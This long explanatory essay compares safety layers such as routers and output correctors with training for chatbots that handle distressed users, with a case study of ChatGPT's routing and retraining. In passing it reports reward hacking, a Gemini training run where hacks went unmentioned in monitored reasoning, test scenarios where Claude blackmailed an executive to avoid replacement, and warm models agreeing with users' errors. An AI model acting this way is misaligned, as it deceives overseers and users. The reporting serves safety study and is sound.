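**Example replies.** In supervised fine-tuning, people (or another model) write good replies to thousands of messages. The training program checks how probable the model finds each word of an example, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is

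L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)]

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th word after reading the message and the words before it. If training raises the probability of a word from 0.1 to 0.5, that word's contribution to L falls from 2.3 to 0.7. After enough examples in which the reply to a bleak message starts by asking about the person, the model usually starts that way for bleak messages it has never seen.

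**Human ratings.** People find it easier to recognize a good reply than to write one. So the model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a gentle question scores 2 and the cheerful list of CV tips scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the question 73% of the time.

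During training, the model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward score r, so training maximizes r − βK. K measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how strongly to penalize that change. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well.

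The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. The security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that when the reward depends on a check, a model may find ways to satisfy the check without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. Gray Swan's tests of agents working on tasks suggest that the best new models rarely do this. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, while several competitors cheated more than 10% of the time. In an emotional conversation, by contrast, the check is whether a rater liked the reply, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness.

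In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, people write principles for how the model should behave. The model criticizes its own replies and rewrites them to fit the principles, and the rewritten versions become training examples. A model can also replace human raters in judging which of two replies fits the principles better. The principles may look just like a layer's instructions, but once training has changed the model's weights, the prompt doesn't have to include them.

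Developers combine these methods. OpenAI, for instance, has retrained ChatGPT's models on conversations with people in distress.

### What each can change, know and reach

| | Layer | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text going into or out of the model, or which model answers | The weights |
| Who can change it | Whoever runs the application | The model's developer and, on a smaller scale, outsiders who fine-tune it |
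| What information it can use | The user, the setting and the conversation so far | Examples, ratings and principles collected beforehand |
| Where it applies | Conversations that pass through it | Wherever the model runs, though unevenly |

People outside AI companies have more access to training than arguments for layers usually imply. Ibrahim and two colleagues at Oxford retrained open models with up to 70 billion weights by training a small set of added weights on a server with two or three graphics processors. They also retrained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells to developers. A clinic could do the same, though it couldn't build a model of that quality from scratch. OpenAI's service also doesn't reveal the weights or give full control over training.

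The difference in information is harder to overcome. Training can teach a model to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult, but it can't identify which of them is typing. A layer in a school's application has data showing that the user is a pupil and perhaps which counselor is on duty. A layer in a clinic's application could have a record that a therapist has assigned an exposure exercise, and withhold the crisis line referral that would interrupt it.

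The layer can pass such facts to the model, but training largely determines what the model does with them, so the two approaches often work together. In Peart and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 gave weak replies to scattered signs of distress, which showed that having the facts isn't enough.

Training changes the model's weights, so it carries over to every application that uses them. A layer in one company's chat application has no effect for a person who uses the same model through another company's application, or who sets it to work as an agent with access to their email. A layer can cover an agent only if it sits between the agent and its tools, as Watson and colleagues' superego does.

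However, the effects of training spread unevenly, and developers can't yet predict how far a new habit will spread. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay, describes two experiments with opposite results. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, for example advising a bored user to try expired medication. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless it was told its answer would be graded.

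Corrective training can be just as uneven across tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic used human ratings to correct a model that had learned to cheat and deceive, and the model then behaved well in chat but not in programming. All of these experiments concern misconduct, and kindness may generalize differently. If it doesn't, a model that is gentle with a grieving user in chat could still send a brisk reply to a condolence letter when it handles that user's email as an agent.

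### Warmer and less accurate

Training can also change behavior that developers didn't mean to change. Ibrahim and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a model to sound warm, as makers of companion and counseling applications often do. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations with more empathy and validation but the same meaning and facts. Then they trained five models on the warmer replies and tested them on questions with definite answers.

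The warm versions made more mistakes. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from starting rates of between 4% and 35%. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, since the averages are mostly lower.)

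The gap was largest when the message also expressed sadness, which is where an emotional-ethical layer would matter most. The warm models' error rate was then 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When the message expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

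The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models scored almost the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A company that relied on those tests could release a warm model without noticing that it makes more errors.

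Adding warmth through a layer instead of training can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt, as a simple layer would. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than with training, but they still reached 14 points for one model and 12 for another when users stated a wrong belief. EthicMind instructs its generator to be warm, but Deng and colleagues didn't score its replies for factual accuracy, which also matters when someone in despair asks whether a dose of painkillers is safe.

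A layer could also let the model answer first, with no instruction about tone, and then use a second call to make the finished answer gentler. GPT-4o did similar rewriting to produce the training data, and the researchers compared 50 of its rewrites with the originals. The rewriting model would be given the correct answer, which should help, but nobody tested this arrangement on the accuracy questions. Chang's rewrite of the statement about immigrants shows that a program asked to change only the tone may change the content too.

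Better training examples may reduce the side effects of making a model warmer. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into producing harmful material, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. Models trained on these conversations were harder to talk into producing harmful material. Perhaps people who are warm in ordinary conversation also tend to give in, and a model learns both unless the examples separate them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on the way skilled therapists disagree with their clients.

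Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024 and a simpler training process than the large companies use, so warmth may reduce the reliability of today's chatbots less, or not at all.

### Does a wrapper align the model?

Even if a layer made every reply a user sees accurate and considerate, the model behind it would have the same weights and would still produce the same bad drafts without it. On one view, the layer has therefore contained the model rather than aligned it, because the model's aims, so far as it has any, haven't changed. The obvious reply is that a draft can't hurt a chatbot's user if they never see it.

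*Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, a post debated on LessWrong, proposes a more ambitious version of this idea. It argues that a model trained only to continue text can't be aligned, because it wouldn't know what information to share, when, and with whom, so it needs a good operator. The operator would be a smaller AI, trained for alignment and wrapped around the language model. This wrapper would handle all contact with the world and call on the language model for most of the thinking.

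One proposal is to align only a wrapper around the language model, in the hope that the model itself would need no alignment training. Its author doesn't know how to train the wrapper, but suggests that a small system communicating in text should at least be easier to align than a large opaque one. The wrapper wouldn't need to contain all of human values, because it could learn about them by asking the language model the right questions.

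EthicMind takes a similar approach, asking GPT-4o for moral rules and then having it apply them. This depends on GPT-4o being willing to state sensible rules and follow them, which is a result of core alignment. A wrapper with its own training would depend on that training instead. Either way, somebody has to align the weights of some model, unless the layer consists only of simple hand-written rules. The proposal makes the model that needs aligning smaller, which could be an advantage, but that model still has to be aligned.

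The main objection in the comments concerns actions whose effects are too complex or subtle for people to judge. A wrapper much less capable than the model couldn't judge them either, and one that was capable enough would itself be a powerful AI with the same alignment problem. The commenter still thinks a wrapper could postpone trouble, which would be valuable. The author replies that the wrapper may only need to work for one step beyond human researchers, after which the AI could help align its successor. Another commenter doubts that small steps help much, because every system in the chain would have to make the next one safely.

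That debate isn't about chatbots that comfort people, and the objection has much less force for the job-loss message, because a small model can tell that a cheerful list of CV tips is the wrong answer. The objection is somewhat stronger when the reply contains medical advice that the checker doesn't understand, or when the model takes actions. A bad draft does no harm until someone reads it, but if an agent has already emailed the user's former employer, checking its final message to the user is too late to stop that email.

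Cryptographers proved in 2025 that a filter much weaker than the model it guards can't catch every harmful request. The proof relies on unproven assumptions about how hard certain puzzles are to solve. This limit matters mainly for people who disguise requests on purpose. Most distressed users aren't trying to get past a filter, but hidden meanings also occur outside cryptography, as with the Ash user who had a private code of shapes and colors.

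The choice between a layer and training also depends on why the model behaves badly. Anthropic researchers who studied transcripts of models sabotaging work in tests point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead. If the model overlooked the user's despair, a note from the layer may be enough. If it noticed the despair and carried on, perhaps because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, a note may not help. The layer would then have to block or replace the reply, and the lasting fix would be to change the training.

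For a chat application, checking the replies users receive is a sensible way to test the layer but a poor way to test the model, because those replies cover only the messages people happened to send while the layer was on.

### Good words and hidden shortcuts

If the aims matter, developers need evidence about them beyond polite replies. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) draws on twenty years' experience as a psychiatrist treating sexual offenders. Some patients learn the vocabulary of a treatment program perfectly but don't change their behavior, which clinicians treat as a warning sign. Fukui looked for a similar pattern in four language models.

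Each simulation put ten copies of a model in a group conversation for 16 turns, while a scripted facilitator escalated from harmless topics to sexual remarks, shaming and threats of exclusion. The copies wrote public remarks, private monologues and whispers. Across more than 600 simulations in English and Japanese, Fukui varied the ethical instructions in the system prompt: none, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of a thoughtful person.

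Fukui then measured how much of the instructions' wording each model repeated and counted phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "another option" or "they might feel". The table gives the English results. The wording scores are for instructions that gave rules with reasons, while the phrase counts combine all kinds of instruction.

| Model | Overlap with the instructions' wording | Deliberation phrases | Deliberation phrases per 1,000 characters |
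|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.552 | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.544 | 9.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.498 | 43.7 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 0.479 | 39.2 | 0.87 |

In its written output, GPT-4o mini repeated the instructions most and deliberated least. Its lead in repetition is small, though. Claude used eleven times as many deliberation phrases, but it also wrote about two and a half times as much text, and adjusting for length reduces the gap to about four times. Fukui writes that GPT-4o mini remained an order of magnitude below both Claude and Qwen3 in both languages, but the figures support this only for Qwen3 in English. A model can also write "another option" without weighing anything. Fukui calls the measures exploratory and stresses that they describe behavior, not the mechanism behind it.

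The study is still useful to someone building a layer because it gave its instructions as prompts, which many layers also add. Checking a reply for the right ethical vocabulary is clearly a weak test. In an earlier study with Llama in Japanese, a bare list of rules widened the gap between private monologue and public behavior, and adding reasons narrowed it. Fukui's firmest result is that the new study confirmed this pattern for Llama in Japanese, but no other model showed all of it. A designer who moves a layer to a different model therefore can't assume that its prompts will work the same way.

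Google found stronger evidence during training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. That works only while the model writes down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the accompanying safety report's figures, which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model.

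Over the run, features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, even though words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If the total rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, so the drop in suspicious words would mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant.

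Anthropic has had accidents similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward signal while Claude Mythos was being trained, and that the same error affected two earlier models. Written reasoning can also become misleading even when training doesn't penalize it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks where cheating was possible, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

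A model trained to avoid a layer's alarms could learn to write harmful replies that don't set them off, and the layer would then report no problems. Developers who combine a layer with training may run into this because the alarms look like ideal training data, since each one marks a reply that needs improving. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. Developers can still learn from the alarms, for example by having clinicians study them and write new examples, as long as they keep an independent test that is never used in training.

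### Changing the state inside the model

Steering, a method that researchers use to study models, falls between adding a layer and training the model. As a model processes text, each stage passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs but does not change the weights.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used it to study emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found the activation pattern for each of 171 emotions in three steps:

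1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over all 1,200 stories for that emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, so that only what was distinctive about this one remained. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

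The result is a vector v, a list of numbers that represents a concept such as "desperate" or "calm". To steer the model, the researchers replace its activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the concept. The effect lasts only as long as they keep adding the vector. The researchers stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

They then tested whether the vectors affect behavior. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant and learned that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, though the released model rarely does this. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate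 and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution.

Suppressing "calm" made the model cheat with visible agitation, including outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A layer that checks the emotional tone of the text, as Dike does, would not have flagged those cases.

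Steering also has side effects that are hard to predict. Suppressing "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if it had removed some hesitation. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Turning one emotion up or down in a product could therefore cause new problems, and a developer would have to test each change as carefully as a round of training.

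Steering requires access to the model's activations, so developers can use it on their own models and anyone can use it on an open one. A small firm that rents a closed model can't use it, so steering lacks one of the main attractions of a layer.

Reading the vectors without adding them is less intrusive. The researchers gave the model a message from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left, and had just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" vector was strongly active just before the model replied, though the message didn't contain that word. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector was more active and the "calm" vector less active at higher doses, though only the number in the message had changed. A classifier trained on explicit danger could miss implicit signals like these.

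A layer with access to these readings might detect despair in the job-loss message even if the model's draft didn't address it. It would need a way to tell whose emotion it was detecting, because the vectors track whichever emotion matters most to the text at that moment, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. The vectors also don't keep a continuous record of anyone's mood, so the layer would have to store the readings itself. The twelve test messages of this kind are far too few to estimate how often the layer would raise false alarms.

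Anthropic suggests using the readings to monitor the model itself, since a spike in the "desperate" reading could be an early warning of misconduct. It also advises against training models to hide emotional expression, because they might learn to mask the underlying patterns rather than lose them. Such masking hasn't been shown for emotions, but something close to it happened to the written reasoning in Google's training run.

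## What happened when ChatGPT used both?

In autumn 2025, OpenAI began routing ChatGPT's emotional conversations to different models and, within weeks, retrained the default model to handle them better. In December it removed the router for the hundreds of millions of users on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. This is by far the largest trial of either approach, but OpenAI didn't run it as an experiment.

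### A second job for the router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The router was originally meant to pick out hard questions. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that if the system detected signs of acute distress, it would also send the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

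By the end of the month the company was testing this. In a statement reprinted in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router judged each message separately and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the model answering if the user asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this covers far more than acute distress.

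Suppose someone using GPT-4o, an older model, typed the job-loss message. A GPT-5 model would probably answer it, and GPT-4o might answer the next one, about CV layout. It is harder to guess which model would answer the question about bridges. OpenAI wrote that the router considers the conversation's context, but didn't explain how. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* said it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be. OpenAI hasn't published a false alarm rate either, and because crises are rare, even an accurate router would mostly switch models on people who were fine.

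Users who ran their own tests identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" that answered many of the rerouted messages, and apparently another that handled requests that might be illegal. One user, Lex, found that harmless emotional or personal messages were often rerouted, as were questions about the model's persona or awareness. Tests like these can show that harmless messages get rerouted, but they can't establish how often it happens overall.

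### What users objected to, and why OpenAI did it

Many users were angry that they couldn't see the switch or refuse it. Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. He compares this to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. The paying customer who started the thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* on OpenAI's forum wanted to lock a chat to GPT-4o and couldn't.

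By November, ChatGPT was marking at least some of the switches. In OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit, users complained about replies labelled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". According to The Decoder, the session drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Some users reported setting off the router by venting about work or playing a violent scene in Dungeons & Dragons.

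The change of tone also bothered them. Many had chosen GPT-4o because they found it warm, and GPT-5 struck them as cold, or like a therapist trying too hard to keep a distance. Because the router worked message by message, the tone tended to change just after the user had said something personal, which is about the worst time for it. Some neurodivergent users, and others who relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts under stress, reported that the inconsistency made it harder to use, so for them a false alarm is more than a brief annoyance.

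OpenAI had good reasons to distrust the model these users wanted. In spring 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed destructive feelings, including suicidal ones, and the company had to withdraw the update. A lawsuit accused ChatGPT of helping a teenager end his life. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to persuade to break them. ChatGPT already had a router, so the company could give users of every model this protection without retraining the models.

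Most people never open the model menu, so leaving them to pick a safer model would have protected very few. An opt-out would also have been risky, because people in crisis who are attached to GPT-4o may be the ones who opt out. The critics on Reddit were mostly keen, technically minded users, so their complaints don't show how the typical user felt. These arguments support switching models, but they don't justify doing it without telling users, because OpenAI could have labelled every switch from the start with little or no loss of protection.

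### Retraining the default model

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, the fast model that most people used. The company described the work on October 27. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or giving advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of trouble in a conversation and to good and bad responses.

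One of OpenAI's examples is a frightened user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It suggests calming exercises and asks whether the user would talk to a doctor or a friend. Another user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the model replies warmly that it is there to add to the people in their life, not to replace them.

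OpenAI scored the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Clinicians separately compared the October version's replies with those of GPT-4o.

| Subject | Acceptable replies, August model | Acceptable replies, October model | Fall in bad replies between the two | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
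| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

The jump from 27% to 92% is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report of the safety tests, explains that the company built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Tests chosen this way give those models very low scores, and almost any other model would do better. Many of the conversations also start with bad replies from older models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), so the scores partly measure whether a model can recover from another model's mistakes. That is useful to know, but ordinary conversations don't begin that way.

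OpenAI also wrote the standard. It used the same guides to teach the model and track its progress, and a language model did the scoring. A high score therefore shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted it to learn, but not that the guides describe what is best for a person in distress.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, though some of the raters may have helped to write the ideal replies. The clinicians rated about 1,800 replies and didn't always agree with one another. Their ratings showed a smaller improvement. The new model gave 39% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, or 61 for every 100. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the automated tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, but the 92% figure alone makes the improvement look too large.

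The retrained model became slightly worse at answering factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short questions of this kind, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its rate of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy when they trained models to be warm. Few users would notice a drop as small as OpenAI's, and the company doesn't say what caused it.

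OpenAI also estimated that, in real use, replies that fell short of its guides became about 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania or self-harm, and about 80% less common where users seemed too attached to ChatGPT. But the router was running at the same time, moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and the company had expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI attributes the improvement for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The published figures don't separate better replies that GPT-4o users may have received because of the router from those that GPT-5 Instant users may have received because of the retraining.

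The retraining also changed where the router sent these messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new GPT-5 Instant handled them as well as the reasoning model and answered faster, so the router would send them to GPT-5 Instant from October 3. For people already using GPT-5 Instant, routing therefore no longer changed which model answered.

### Why the router went

In a release note of December 11, 2025, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it would stop automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning. It said the aim was "to maximize choice". These users would get the new GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select reasoning themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the automatic router.

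WIRED reported a less flattering reason, according to The Decoder. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Those models also cost more to run. Soon after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The company also said that GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat the reasoning models on most of its safety tests, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

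The reported fall in daily use concerned the whole router, which also handled mathematics, code and anything else that looked hard, so it doesn't show that people left because they disliked the emotional routing. The figure would include people who gave up waiting for an answer about their tax return as well as people who felt patronized after a bad day. Messages about distress should have been among the quicker ones by then, since OpenAI had said in October that they would go to the fast model, though the "thinking mini" labels that users saw in November suggest that some went to a small reasoning model.

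### ChatGPT at the end of 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users can no longer be moved away from it. In May it added two safeguards outside the default model. One was the safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to another. The other, described in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, lets an adult nominate a "Trusted Contact". If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, it warns the user that it may alert this person and encourages the user to contact them first. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, which contains no transcript.

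The state of the router is less clear. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers as well, but its *ChatGPT release notes* add that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". In October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still had a similar sentence. By early December, OpenAI had removed that sentence and the rest of the paragraph on automatic switching without explanation.

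This could mean that the safety switch is gone, or only that OpenAI tidied the page. OpenAI also didn't specify what "safety" covers. It might include distress, or only requests about weapons and hacking, which the same help page mentions elsewhere. Both statements were about paying subscribers, so we can't tell from them what happens to free users. ChatGPT clearly still combines a trained model with safeguards around it, but we can no longer tell from OpenAI's public pages whether a distressed message goes to a different model.

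The trained model, meanwhile, hasn't improved steadily. GPT-5.1 Instant, which came out six weeks after the October update, did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for mental health and emotional reliance. In early measurements of real use, it appeared to do slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but neither result was firm.

A larger drop came in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user keeps pushing the model over a long conversation about self-harm. The previous default model, as updated in June, kept 96.7% of its messages within OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.1% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol's messages broke the policy three times as often as the previous model's, though still less often than those of the versions before June.

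OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. When it tried the new models with real users, it saw no increase in bad replies. The safeguards may have prevented the additional bad replies, or real users may rarely push the model as hard as the simulated ones did. OpenAI said it would investigate the mismatch. ChatGPT has since begun moving to GPT-6 models, so the August scores may not describe what users get now.

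Outside researchers have also found improvement over a longer period, using tests that OpenAI didn't write. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, mentions a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

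### Does a better model make the layer redundant?

For routing, the argument that better models make layers unnecessary is a strong one. Let d be the share of sensitive messages that the default model answers well, m the share that the special model answers well, and s the router's sensitivity. With the router, the share answered well is

d + s(m − d)

For psychosis and mania, for example, the August default's score was d = 27%. OpenAI considered the reasoning model about equal to the October version of GPT-5 Instant, which makes m about 92%. If the router caught 80% of these messages, routing would raise the share of good replies from 27% to 79%. Retraining the default raises it to 92%, because nobody has to detect the messages first. Once d equals m, the second term is zero and even a perfect router adds nothing, while users still have to put up with the changes of tone.

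That seems to be roughly what happened in October 2025, and it is the best evidence in this case for redundancy. That redundancy depends on d staying level with m, but the later scores show that a new default can slip. OpenAI recognized this in its GPT-5.1 report, which named routing to safer models as a possible remedy if real use turned out worse than expected. It did something similar in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than the previous model on a test of sexual content and OpenAI relied on an extra safeguard outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users.

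The comparison also covered only OpenAI's own general-purpose models. A specialist model, trained with clinicians only to help people in crisis, might still beat the default by enough to make routing worthwhile.

The argument is much weaker for layers that give the model information or do things it can't. Training can't give a model knowledge of a suicidal message from last week's conversation or a way to alert a friend. OpenAI added safeguards for both in May 2026, although its default model was by then newer than the one it had called good enough to work without the router. The safety summaries also seem to have avoided the router's main drawback. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

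Better models can also improve the layer. SLIP, the layer for a diary app, missed a manic episode when it used a smaller model but detected it when it used GPT-5.

We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have removed the router if it had been cheap, fast and popular. A company that wanted to save money would have cited the same test scores as one that had honestly concluded the router was useless. Those scores are a reason to think the removal did little harm, but they compare models with one another, not ChatGPT with and without the router.

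A direct test would give all users the same default model but keep the router for only a random half. Clinicians would then judge the replies to sensitive messages without knowing which half they came from. OpenAI already runs similar trials before it releases a model. Its trials in November 2025 were too small to support firm conclusions about such rare conversations, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI could run a much larger one.

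## What does keeping the layer separate gain and cost?

OpenAI could remove the router from ChatGPT's free plan without retraining any model, because the router was separate software. The main advantage of a layer is that a company can change either the layer or the model without changing the other. But the company also pays for extra computing, often makes users wait longer, and has to run two systems that can interfere with each other.

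### Quick to change, slow to test

If a company learns that its chatbot shows a crisis line to people who only asked about insomnia, it can reword the layer's instructions the same day. Retraining the model would take much longer and might change other behavior. But a small edit to the instructions can also have unintended effects.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured one such edit. Two trainee clinical psychologists agreed on four rules for a mental health chatbot's replies. One rule is that a reply to someone in crisis must include a crisis line. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the user's message and the draft reply, and a text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers. Fixed logic then applies the rules to the answers and either passes the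 reply, adds a line recommending professional help, or replaces the reply with a fallback message. After every change to the rules, a program can check within seconds that they don't contradict each other.

When the clinicians revised the rules, the team also reworded the questions. It tested both versions on the same 500 health questions, which sound risky but had been judged harmless by most of a panel of safety models. The share of replies that the layer replaced rose from 6% to 16%. The new rules alone, applied to the old answers, would have changed one outcome in 500. Most of the rise came from the rewording. A narrower definition of acute distress led the model to answer "undetermined" where it had previously answered "no", and the layer treats "undetermined" as a sign of danger.

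The team could trace the problem to a single question because the layer records which answers triggered which rule, a record that retraining doesn't leave. But they found the problem only because they ran the same 500 questions before and after the edit, and a company that changes its layer in an afternoon may skip that comparison.

The same applies when the underlying model changes and the layer doesn't. EthicMind raised GPT-4o's scores in all six categories of conversation but lowered the small Llama model's scores in two. A company that rents its model may have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier releases a new version.

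### One corrector, eleven models

A layer that only reads and writes text can in principle work with any model. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this idea. They trained a small model on about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an original answer and a corrected one, so that it learned to copy good answers and repair bad ones. They then attached the same corrector, without further training, to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

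The corrector with 7 billion weights made all 11 models more empathetic. On the paper's measure, the gain was 26% for GPT-3.5, 28% for GPT-4 and at least 89% for each of the others. But on a set of harmful questions, the corrector made three of the 11 models less helpful, by up to 6.6%.

In the abstract, Ji and colleagues report an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9%. That figure matches the average of the empathy scores and the scores for reasoning about dialogues, but the average gain was 21.9% on the two tests they label "helpful". The corrector handled single answers, and they left longer conversations to future work. All 11 models are now old, and the smaller empathy gains for the two GPT models suggest that a current model might benefit less.

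Aligner can't start correcting an answer until the model has finished it. Later designs shorten this wait by working more closely with the model, which makes most of them less portable.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects a model's answer one sentence at a time. The model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the model continues from the corrected version. A corrector with 2 billion weights improved the helpfulness of a Llama model with 70 billion by up to 41% and its harmlessness by up to 36%. After many rounds of correction, helpfulness began to fall because the answers became wordy. Wordiness would be a serious fault in a reply to someone who is upset.

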